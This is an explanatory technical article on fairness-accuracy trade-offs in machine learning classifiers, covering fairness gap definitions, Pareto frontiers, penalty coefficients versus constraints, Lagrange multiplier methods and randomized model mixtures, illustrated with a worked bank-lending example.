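# Adaptive fairness-accuracy trade-off methods that adjust constraints during training

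## Fairness gaps, accuracy and the frontier between them

Adaptive fairness-accuracy methods train a classifier while adjusting how strongly it is pushed to treat groups equally. A classifier sorts cases into categories, in this field usually two, such as approving or refusing a loan, or rating a defendant likely or unlikely to reoffend. Classifiers trained on past records often favour one group, or make more mistakes about one group than another. Engineers can train them to reduce these differences, but this usually lowers accuracy. The simplest method fixes in advance how much weight these differences get. Adaptive methods adjust that weight during training, or adjust the size of the difference they permit or the weight of individual training examples.

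### Three fairness gaps

The sensitive attribute, S, is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups. Y is the true label (1 if an applicant would repay a loan, 0 if not), and Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval). Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the bank's model predicts correctly whether each applicant would repay.

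Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates, and zero means equal treatment by that measure. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, a bank that approves exactly those people makes every decision correctly but has a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity because it rules out the perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ. They also repeated an older complaint that a bank could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, as long as the approval rates matched.

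Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1 this equalizes true positive rates (the share of repayers who get a loan), and with y = 0 it equalizes false positive rates (the share of defaulters who get one). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the y = 1 condition. The bank's perfect decisions have no gap on either measure.

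Equalized odds involves two differences, which researchers combine into one number in different ways. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) adds them, while *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) averages them, so a gap of 0.10 in the first paper would be 0.05 in the second. Chai and colleagues also prove that when base rates (the shares of truly positive cases) differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds can be no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer, which for this bank means 50% accuracy.

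### The frontier

Take the bank with its perfect decisions and its demographic parity gap of 0.20. To bring the gap down by 0.01 it must either refuse one person in A who would repay or approve one person in B who would not. Either way it makes one mistake in 200 decisions, which is half a percentage point of accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − 0.5 × (0.20 − gap)

| Gap | Mistakes in 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
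| 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 92.5% |
| 0 | 20 | 90% |

No algorithm can do better than this line. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates. Within any group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share who would repay and the share the bank approves. Repayment rates here differ by 0.20, so if approval rates differ by g, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.20 − g. With groups of equal size, the overall error rate is half the sum of the two rates, so it is at least (0.20 − g)/2.

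The accuracy lost by closing the gap depends on the relative sizes of the groups. With 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, and the same repayment rates as before, the bank could close the gap by approving 20 extra people in B. Overall accuracy would be 98%, but one in five decisions about group B would be wrong.

The two numbers also don't show who is affected by the mistakes. In the original example, the bank can reduce the gap to zero in two ways, both with 90% accuracy. It can refuse 20 repayers in A, which lowers A's true positive rate to 67% while B's stays at 100%, an equal opportunity gap of 0.33. Or it can approve 20 people in B who will default, which preserves equal opportunity but gives loans to a third of B's defaulters and none of A's.

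In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), one model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and gap and strictly better on at least one. The bank's model, with 92.5% accuracy at a gap of 0.05, dominates a rival with 91% accuracy at the same gap. The frontier is the set of achievable accuracy and gap pairs that no other achievable pair dominates, and the operating point is the pair at which the bank runs its model.

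The bank's frontier is a straight line only because its model predicts every applicant's repayment with certainty. Real frontiers usually curve. If an applicant has probability p of repaying, reversing the best decision about that person adds |2p − 1| mistakes on average, a quantity that is also central to Sakata and Fukuchi's analysis. That is a tenth of a mistake for someone with a 55% chance of repaying and a whole mistake for someone certain to repay. A bank with an uncertain model can therefore close the first part of its gap with little loss of accuracy by reversing borderline decisions, but each further step adds more mistakes.

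Papers use the word "frontier" for two things. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every possible decision rule, so their frontier depends on the population, the decision maker's gains and losses, and the fairness measure, but not on the algorithm. Many experimental papers instead plot the best results that one kind of model reached. Such a curve covers only some of the possible decision rules and can lie inside the true frontier, so, as Wilms and Heitz point out, it cannot show whether the decision maker could have done as well with less inequality. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, offer a way to measure the distance between such a curve and the true frontier. They estimate the lowest achievable error at each permitted fairness gap from each example's group and its probability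 of a positive label, without training a classifier for each gap.

### Putting the gap into training

Researchers intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data, for instance by reweighting or resampling examples. In-processing changes the training. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its decisions, typically by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a count of 341 studies, of which 212 worked on training, 123 on the data and 56 on the decisions, with some overlap. Post-processing can move to a new operating point without retraining, but Sakata and Fukuchi note that it often gives up more accuracy than necessary. In-processing can get closer to the frontier but usually needs a new training run for each target. The adaptive methods are mostly in-processing methods.

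Training means adjusting the model's parameters, θ, to lower a loss, which is a smooth measure of how wrong the predictions are. The gap can enter as a penalty:

minimize loss(θ) + c × gap(θ)

Here c, the penalty coefficient, is a weight that the engineer sets beforehand. Or it can enter as a constraint:

minimize loss(θ) subject to gap(θ) ≤ ε

The constraint level ε is the largest gap the engineer permits, and a model is feasible if it meets every constraint at its stated level. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prefer constraints to penalties because a constraint has an absolute meaning. A requirement that a classifier find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing however many other constraints there are, whereas the effect of each penalty weight depends on the others. In the loan example, ε = 0.05 picks out the point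 with 92.5% accuracy, but a value of c does not directly specify the permitted gap.

Both formulas are hard to optimize with gradient-based training, which relies on calculating how the objective would change if each parameter moved a little. A small move might raise an applicant's score from 0.62 to 0.63, but with an approval threshold of 0.5 the decision stays the same. The approval rate therefore has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Where a score crosses the threshold, one more or one fewer applicant is approved, so the rate jumps and has no slope at that point. These jumps also destroy convexity, as *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, so a solution that is best locally is no longer guaranteed to be best overall.

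Training therefore uses a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the rate. The crudest surrogate replaces each yes-or-no decision with the applicant's raw score. A common refinement uses the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve that maps the distance t from the threshold to a value between 0 and 1.

A small surrogate gap does not guarantee a small true gap. For example, if four of ten applicants in group A score 0.9 and the other six score 0.1, while all ten in group B score 0.42, both groups average 0.42 and the surrogate gap is zero. Yet a threshold of 0.5 approves 40% of A and nobody in B. Lowering the surrogate gap does not necessarily lower the true gap, according to *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026).

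Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the discrepancy the surrogate-fairness gap and trace much of it to examples far from the threshold. Under the raw-score surrogate, one approved applicant at distance 50 from the threshold counts as much as fifty at distance 1, although each receives only one approval. The covariance between score and group, a popular fairness constraint, has the same weakness because it is the raw-score surrogate multiplied by a constant. For two groups of equal size, the constant is 1/4, so a covariance limit of 0.05 lets average scores differ by 0.20 and puts no useful limit on the gap in approval rates.

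Bounded surrogates do better at limiting the true gap. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state that if every example's surrogate value lies within γ of either 0 or 1, a surrogate gap of at most ε keeps the true gap on the same data to at most ε + γ. The exact worst case is slightly higher, at (ε + γ)/(1 − γ). For example, with γ = 0.1, a ninth of one group can sit at 0.9 and the rest at 0 while everyone in the other group sits at 0.1, which gives a surrogate gap of zero and a true gap of 0.11. A steep curve is still advisable, because few values then land in the middle. With their own algorithm, Khatti and colleagues found that steeper curves improved results, and they did not find that steepness made training harder.

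### When the trade-off shrinks

The bank loses accuracy because demographic parity requires equal approval rates even though true repayment rates differ between groups. If either condition were absent, the perfect model would have no gap to close.

Errors in the records can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose 60 people in B would repay, but the bank's files list 20 of them as defaulters. A model that matches the files has a measured accuracy of 100% and a gap of 0.20, but its real accuracy is 90%. A model that approves all 60 has no gap and is right about everyone, but its measured accuracy is only 90% because the 20 mislabeled people are counted as errors.

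*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives conditions under which training on biased data with a fairness constraint finds the classifier that is most accurate on unbiased data. In one of the paper's models of bias, positive examples from the disadvantaged group are missing from the training data at random. In another, some of them are labeled negative. Either bias can make a classifier that rejects everyone in that group look accurate. An equal opportunity constraint rules out this classifier because its true positive rate for the group is zero. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint, since removing positives at random does not change the share of the remaining ones that it accepts. Blum and Stangl prove that constrained training recovers the best classifier if the labels are not too noisy and the advantaged group is large enough. Demographic parity succeeds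 under narrower conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to more general data distributions and classes of model.

This assumes that the groups have equal true base rates. The bank's files would look the same whether 20 repayers in B were mislabelled or 20 people in B had really defaulted, so the assumption has to be justified by something outside the training data. Blum and Stangl give the example of crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

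Accuracy and fairness can also improve together simply because the first model was poor. If the bank's initial model had 85% accuracy and a gap of 0.20, a better one could reach 90% with no gap. This may be common in experiments. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), individual models trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, had very different error rates by group. Averaging many of them raised accuracy and left a gap in false positive rates of only 1.8 to 3 percentage points. Researchers who start from one unlucky model could therefore credit their fairness method with a gain that averaging alone would also have produced.

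### The datasets

Four sources of data recur in this literature.

- **COMPAS** covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years. Its labels record re-arrest, which depends on where police patrol, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cautions, and a processing error described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) inflates the reoffending rate.
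- **CelebA**, which *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced, has 202,599 face images with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, by the count in *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020). Researchers typically predict one attribute and treat another, often sex, as sensitive.
- **Adult** has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
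- **The American Community Survey tasks**, which come with a software package called Folktables, are the replacement for Adult that Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built from newer census data. They cover income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting, with between 0.6 and 3.2 million rows per task for 2018.

Ding and colleagues wanted to replace the Adult dataset partly because of its income threshold. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th among women, so nearly all the women in the data fall below it. When they rebuilt the dataset with other thresholds, enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. On the newer income task, the effect of the same fairness method varied widely across US states.

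## Why a fixed penalty coefficient does not set a fairness level

Suppose the bank wants a demographic parity gap of at most 0.05 and trains its model by minimizing error + c × gap. On its frontier the error is 0.5 × (0.20 − gap), so the quantity it minimizes is

error + c × gap = 0.10 + (c − 0.5) × gap

If c is below 0.5, this sum is lowest at the largest gap, so the bank keeps its original gap of 0.20. If c is above 0.5, the sum is lowest at a gap of zero. If c is exactly 0.5, the sum is the same at every point on the frontier, so a gap of 0.05 is no better than any other.

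| Gap | Error | Sum at c = 0.4 | Sum at c = 0.5 | Sum at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In *Position* (2025, since revised), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien make the general argument that a weighted sum with fixed coefficients is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. There may be no coefficient that leads to the required solution, and if one exists, finding it can take many training runs. A coefficient also lets an organization relax a requirement without announcing it. The three researchers do not object to penalties for mere preferences.

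### Points that no coefficient reaches

Whether a coefficient can select a point in the middle of a frontier depends on which way the frontier bends. Suppose the bank's model is less certain, so that its frontier curves and its extra error is 2.5 × (0.20 − gap)². Minimizing the sum then means narrowing the gap until any further reduction would add more than c of error per unit of gap. At a gap of 0.05 that rate is 0.75, so c = 0.75 produces the gap the bank wants.

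Ramirez and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the loss and the constraint are both convex, then under standard conditions some coefficient makes the constrained solution a minimizer of the weighted sum. If the loss is strictly convex, that solution is the only minimizer. The bank's straight frontier is the borderline case, where a coefficient of 0.5 makes the constrained solution a minimizer but does the same for every other point on the frontier.

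Neural networks rarely satisfy these conditions. To show what can then go wrong, Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example from Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*:

minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

Here cos x represents the error and sin x the gap. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted x is the one at which sin x equals ε. For ε = 0.5, this x is π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

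The penalized version minimizes cos x + c sin x, which equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. The function is concave between these points, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint is badly violated. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare but has the worst possible objective. No c puts the minimum at π/6, not even the theoretically correct weight for this constraint, ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58. With that weight, π/6 is the maximum, at 1.15, while the ends are at 1 and 0.58.

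A plot with the gap on one axis and the error on the other shows why. The ideal model is at the origin, and all points with the same value of error + c × gap lie on a straight line whose slope depends on c. Minimizing the sum means moving this line as far towards the origin as possible while it still touches the achievable points. If the frontier bulges towards the origin, lines with different slopes touch it at different points. The cosine frontier is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so the line always stops at one of its two ends.

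In general, minimizing a weighted sum can reach only points on the frontier's convex envelope, the curve a string would follow if pulled tight along the side facing the origin. No choice of weights reaches the points where the frontier bulges away from that curve.

Even with only three models, there can be one that no penalty coefficient c selects. Suppose a bank has one model with 100% accuracy and a fairness gap of 0.20, one with 94% and 0.10, and one with 90% and no gap. No model is better than another on both measures. If training minimizes the error rate plus c times the gap, the middle model beats the first only when c is above 0.6 and beats the last only when c is below 0.4, so no value of c selects it. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a similar case with three decision policies and reports that a weighted sum finds the outer two but misses the middle one, even though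 the middle one has the highest value.

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2020) had already applied this argument to fairness, pointing out that almost all fairness methods that act during training minimize a weighted sum. They proposed minimizing whichever of the two weighted terms is larger, which can in principle reach every point on the frontier. On census income data with sex as the sensitive attribute, their method found 44 models that no other model from the same method dominated. A penalty method that trains a second network to guess people's group from the predictions found 13 such models. But the two methods also penalized different kinds of unfairness, and the scoring used the kind that Wei and Niethammer's method minimized, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighted sum.

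One way around the convex-envelope limit while keeping fixed coefficients is to mix models at random. If the bank with three models used the first for a random half of its applicants and the last for the others, it would average 95% accuracy at a gap of 0.10, which beats the middle model. Cotter and colleagues use such mixtures for problems that are not convex, and show that a mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. But two identical applicants can then get different decisions.

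The other is to penalize only the part of the gap that exceeds the permitted level:

error + c × max(0, gap − ε)

On the bank's straight frontier with ε = 0.05, every c above 0.5 now gives a gap of exactly 0.05. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, every c above about 1.73 makes π/6 the lowest point. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. So the failure comes from the weighted sum, which has no ε in it, not from fixing the coefficient. Cotter and colleagues still consider these penalties a poor match for constraints on rates. Checking whether the gap exceeds ε requires a pass through the whole dataset, whereas neural network training normally saves time by using a small batch of examples at each step.

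It is unclear how often fairness frontiers are non-convex in practice. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate the failure on a constructed function, not on fairness data. They also point out that checking the frontier's shape near ε would require first solving the constrained problem there.

### The cost of finding a coefficient

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, choosing it requires knowing how steep the frontier is at the target. On the curved frontier above, c = 0.75 gives a gap of 0.05. If every reduction in the gap lowered accuracy by twice as much, the same coefficient would give a gap of 0.125. An engineer who reuses a coefficient on another dataset or model therefore has little reason to expect the same gap.

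Engineers usually find the coefficient by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognizes handwritten digits and may keep at most half of its connections. They started with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections, and then repeatedly tried a value in between. They needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of 50%. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so overshooting the limit did little harm in this example, though they describe it as harmful.

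Their other experiment has a clearer trade-off with accuracy. It trains a linear classifier on 400 artificial points that Cotter and colleagues had used before. Half the points are in class 0, and the classifier can separate the two classes almost perfectly. The average predicted probability of class 0 must be at least 70%. This requirement conflicts with accuracy because only half the points belong to that class. It therefore resembles a limit on a fairness gap, although it does not measure one.

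Ramirez and colleagues chose 20 values from 0 to 100 and used each in two ways. First they used it as a fixed penalty coefficient. Then they used it as the dual step size for a multiplier, a weight that rises during training while the requirement is unmet and falls when there is room to spare. Some of the results were:

| Value | Fixed coefficient: probability | Fixed coefficient: accuracy | Multiplier: probability | Multiplier: accuracy |
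|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

None of the 20 penalty coefficients produced a model within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 dual step sizes did. The other five step sizes were the smallest, and the multiplier grew too slowly or, with a step size of zero, not at all. At the target, the multiplier method had 84% accuracy on the training data, compared with 74% for the nearest penalized model that met the requirement.

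As Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a finer grid might well contain a coefficient that works. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the tested values of 1 and 2.15, so the obvious next step would be to try a few more coefficients in that interval. The experiment is therefore evidence that coefficients are harder to tune than dual step sizes, but it does not show that a fixed coefficient cannot reach the target. The extra runs hardly matter for this classifier, which trains in about five seconds, but each one could take a lot of compute for a large network.

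Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the search can be systematic when the problem is convex. They use a strongly convex objective, one curved enough to have a single, stable minimum, and prove that under mild conditions the true gap changes continuously with the coefficient. They also track which group the gap favours. If it favours one group at a coefficient of 0 and the other at a coefficient of 1, it must be zero at some value in between, and halving the interval ten times comes close to that value.

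Lohaus and colleagues tested this search on six datasets and got gaps very close to zero on all of them. Of the methods they compared it with, only the constrained method from Cotter and colleagues did as well. The search could also target a gap of 0.05, since a gap that changes continuously must pass through every intermediate value. But every round trains another model and compares its gap with the target, so the permitted level must still be specified, in the search instead of the training objective.

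A further reply is that penalties generally work in the expected direction. In simulations by Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, raising the coefficient from 0 to 10 reduced the difference between groups and increased the error in every setting they plotted. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a coefficient c₁ leads to error e₁ and gap g₁, and a larger coefficient c₂ leads to e₂ and g₂. If training finds the true minimum each time, each solution must be at least as good as the other under its own coefficient:

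e₁ + c₁g₁ ≤ e₂ + c₁g₂

e₂ + c₂g₂ ≤ e₁ + c₂g₁

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives (c₂ − c₁)(g₂ − g₁) ≤ 0, so the larger coefficient cannot produce the larger gap. This holds for a frontier of any shape, including the cosine example, where the stand-in for the gap drops from 1 to 0 as c passes 1.

So a coefficient reliably controls the direction of change, but not its size. In another of Lin and Booth's simulations, the outcome depended mainly on a feature that also revealed group membership, and coefficients between 0 and 3 produced error rates from about 10% to 30%. When the outcome depended mainly on a feature unrelated to group, the same coefficients produced error rates from about 18% to 25%. Lin and Booth use a stated limit when predicting a continuous quantity and a penalty when predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

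Penalties are also simple. They need one loss function and an ordinary optimizer, and *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods that act during training, supplies ready-made code. But they save little computing time. In Ramirez and colleagues' measurements, updating a multiplier made a run 5% longer in the 70% experiment and less than 2% longer for the digit-recognition network. The bigger drawback of multipliers is reliability. Ramirez and colleagues concede that multipliers can oscillate or diverge, and that the remedies add their own settings.

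### Relaxing a requirement unnoticed

In the loan example, lowering c from 0.6 to 0.4 moves the gap from zero to 0.20, which would look like a routine adjustment in a training log. Changing ε from 0 to 0.20 has the same effect, but anyone who reads the new value can see how large a gap the bank now permits. Ramirez and colleagues regard this as an accountability problem. Others can check and contest a stated level, whereas a team that has only a coefficient can accept a somewhat larger gap to gain accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

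This argument is more about how organizations behave than about optimization. The advantage of a constraint is that someone has to write down a limit, though a bank can quietly choose a loose one. A bank that trains with a penalty can still publish a limit of 0.05 and test every model against it before use.

A lender may want approval rates to be closer together without regarding any particular gap as unacceptable. Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty may describe this aim better than a sharp cut-off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) adds that institutions may often be unable to meet fairness constraints exactly. It proves that penalized lending policies range from the most profitable policy, when the coefficient is zero, to the fully constrained one, as the coefficient grows without limit.

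A lender with such a preference would find the sudden jump at c = 0.5 a nuisance, and squaring the gap removes it. Minimizing error + c × gap² on the bank's straight frontier gives a gap of 0.25/c once c is above 1.25, so c = 5 gives 0.05. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) derives similar behaviour for predictions of continuous quantities, with a squared penalty shrinking the remaining difference between groups smoothly and eliminating it only in the limit. The bank could then adjust its gap gradually, but the coefficient would still not specify a level. If closing the gap reduced accuracy by twice as much, c = 5 would give a gap of 0.10. Squaring also doesn't help in the cosine example, where the minimum still jumps from one end to the other at c = 1.

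A stated fairness level can also fail if training applies it to a surrogate for the fairness gap instead of the gap itself. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset with a limit on the difference in average raw scores. Tightening the limit did not change the difference in actual decisions unless they also restricted the model's complexity. The 70% experiment avoided this problem because its requirement was on average probabilities, which gradient-based training can handle directly.

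## Multipliers that follow the measured gap

Multiplier methods update the penalty coefficient during a single training run instead of searching for it. They raise the weight on the gap while the gap is above ε and lower it while the gap is below ε.

### From the constraint to the update rule

The rule comes from the Lagrangian, which joins the error and the constraint in one expression:

L(θ, λ) = error(θ) + λ × (gap(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

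Take any model θ and ask which λ makes L largest. If the gap exceeds ε, L grows without limit as λ grows. If the gap is at most ε, the second term is zero or negative, so the largest value is the error itself, at λ = 0. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

min over θ of [max over λ ≥ 0 of L(θ, λ)]

because every model that breaks the limit gets an infinite value. Researchers often describe this as a game in which one player chooses the model to make L small and the other chooses λ to make it large.

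Training takes the two steps in the opposite order. With λ held fixed, the term −λε is a constant, so minimizing L over θ is ordinary training with a penalty coefficient of λ. Call the lowest value d(λ). As Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, point out, d is concave even when the model is a neural network. Each model contributes a straight line in λ, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave. The line for the best model has slope gap − ε, so moving λ uphill with a dual step size of η gives

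λ ← max(0, λ + η × (gap − ε))

The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward a larger gap. The basic algorithm trains a model for the current λ, measures its gap, updates λ and repeats. Retraining a large network for every update would take too long, so engineers usually take one or a few gradient steps on θ between updates.

### What the multiplier measures

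At the solution, λ is the accuracy gained per unit of loosened constraint. If the bank raises ε from 0.05 to 0.06, it can correct one more mistake per 200 decisions. Accuracy rises by 0.005 for a 0.01 increase in the permitted gap, so λ = 0.5. On the curved frontier, λ is 0.75. Both values match the coefficients in the previous section, but now the algorithm finds them from ε. If the bank permitted a gap of 0.30, the constraint would make no difference and λ would stay at zero.

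With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and a large one means that the requirement is hard to meet without raising the training loss. In the 70% experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, the multiplier settled at 1.83, so loosening the requirement by one percentage point would lower the training loss by about 0.018. The multiplier does not measure how many more decisions would be correct.

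### A run that never settles

Suppose the bank uses ε = 0.05 and η = 1, starts at λ = 0, and finds the best model for each λ. As with a fixed coefficient, the best model's gap on the straight frontier jumps from 0.20 to zero at λ = 0.5. At that value, where models tie, the bank chooses the one with the smallest gap.

| Round | λ | Gap | Accuracy | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.15 |
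| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 90% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.60 |

From round 5 the multiplier cycles through 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. Three rounds in each cycle have a gap of zero and one has a gap of 0.20, so the average gap is 0.05 and the average accuracy is 92.5%. The bank asked for this combination, but no single round produces it. With η = 0.1 the multiplier would stay between 0.495 and 0.51, and the model would still switch between the same two gaps.

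The average comes out right because of the update rule itself. Each round adds η × (gap − ε) to λ, or more if the maximum with zero applies. After T rounds from a start at zero, the total of these additions cannot exceed λ, so

average gap − ε ≤ λ / (ηT)

As long as λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. After 100 rounds the bank's λ is 0.60, and its average gap, including the slow start, is 0.056.

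### Mixtures of models

The bank can turn this average into a decision rule by saving the models and drawing one at random for each applicant. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) measure the error and constraint values of every saved model, then solve a linear program to find the probabilities that give the lowest average error while still meeting the limits on average. Because the bank has a single constraint, it needs only two of the 100 models. It draws a model with no gap with probability 3/4 and the model with a gap of 0.20 with probability 1/4.

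Mixing also helps in the cosine example. Using each end half of the time meets the limit of 0.5 on average and gives an objective of 0.5, compared with 0.87 for the best single point. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small classification example in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy demographic parity are accepting everyone and accepting no one. Each has an error of 1/2, while a randomized rule satisfies parity with an error of 3/8.

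The drawback is that two similar applicants may get different decisions. Suppose the bank closes its gap by refusing 20 repayers in group A. Under the mixture, each of these 20 has a 25% chance of a loan, although all of them are certain to repay. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects to such randomization because it affects people by bad luck, and they need not be the uncertain cases. Refused applicants could also reapply. If the bank draws a new model each time, one of the 20 who applies four times has a 68% chance of at least one approval. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) notes both that the same person may be treated unequally and that randomization is vulnerable to repeated attempts.

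A deterministic rule that refused 15 of the 20 and approved the other five would have the same accuracy and gap. It would also treat similar applicants differently, but each applicant would always get the same decision. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) studied how closely such a rule can approximate a random one in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. Their method, as Wu and colleagues describe it, computes a fixed but random-looking threshold from each applicant's features and approves the applicant if the mixture's approval probability reaches it. About five of the 20 would then get loans, provided their features differ enough to produce different thresholds. But Wu and colleagues prove that this method can give nearly identical people different decisions almost as often as a coin toss would.

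They also analyse a simpler rule, which draws one threshold and uses it for everybody. Similar people then get similar treatment, but the overall rates become unreliable. For the bank, a threshold of at most 0.25 approves all 20 and leaves a gap of 0.20, while any higher threshold refuses all 20 and leaves no gap, so drawing a single threshold amounts to choosing one of the two models permanently. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that tends to give similar applicants the same threshold and different applicants different ones.

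### The reductions approach

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) built the multiplier scheme as a wrapper around ordinary learning algorithms. The wrapper uses the multiplier to set a separate penalty for each possible decision on each training example. The learning algorithm only has to accept these penalties and needs no fairness code of its own.

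In the loan example, one more approval in group A raises the gap by 0.01 and adds 0.01λ to the Lagrangian, while one mistake adds 0.005. Measured in mistakes, every approval in A therefore carries a surcharge of 2λ, and every approval in B carries a discount of the same size:

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Repayer in A | 2λ | 1 |
| Defaulter in A | 1 + 2λ | 0 |
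| Repayer in B | −2λ | 1 |
| Defaulter in B | 1 − 2λ | 0 |

At λ = 0.4, the correct decisions give the lowest total loss. At λ = 0.6, the total loss is lowest when the learner refuses everyone in A, including the repayers, and approves everyone in B, including the defaulters. Unlike the penalty in the run above, the surcharge remains after the gap has closed. A mixture of the two models can still reach the target. Using the perfect model with probability 7/8 and the extreme one with probability 1/8 gives approval rates of 52.5% in A and 47.5% in B, with 92.5% accuracy, but one applicant in eight would get a decision based on group membership alone. The switch between models is this abrupt because the bank knows for certain who will repay. When repayment probabilities vary, a slightly higher surcharge reverses only the borderline decisions.

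Agarwal and colleagues update the multipliers with a method called exponentiated gradient. For each constraint k they keep a running total s_k of η times the violations so far, and set

λ_k = B × exp(s_k) / (1 + Σ exp(s_j))

where the sum runs over all constraints. This keeps every multiplier positive and their sum below a cap, B. The algorithm stops when neither player could improve L by more than a chosen tolerance, ν, and it returns an equal mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. A low cap can leave part of the violation in place, up to (1 + 2ν)/B on top of sampling error. A high cap needs more rounds: the guaranteed maximum grows with the square of B/ν, though only logarithmically with the number of constraints.

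The experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, COMPAS, law students' bar exam records, and Dutch census data. On test data, the method matched or dominated three alternatives within statistical uncertainty: reweighting the examples, relabelling some of them, and setting new thresholds after training. Resetting the thresholds brought the gaps closest to zero, but sometimes with higher error. On most of the datasets, nearly all the methods removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, so those datasets did not test the trade-off severely. The Dutch data had the largest relative increase in error.

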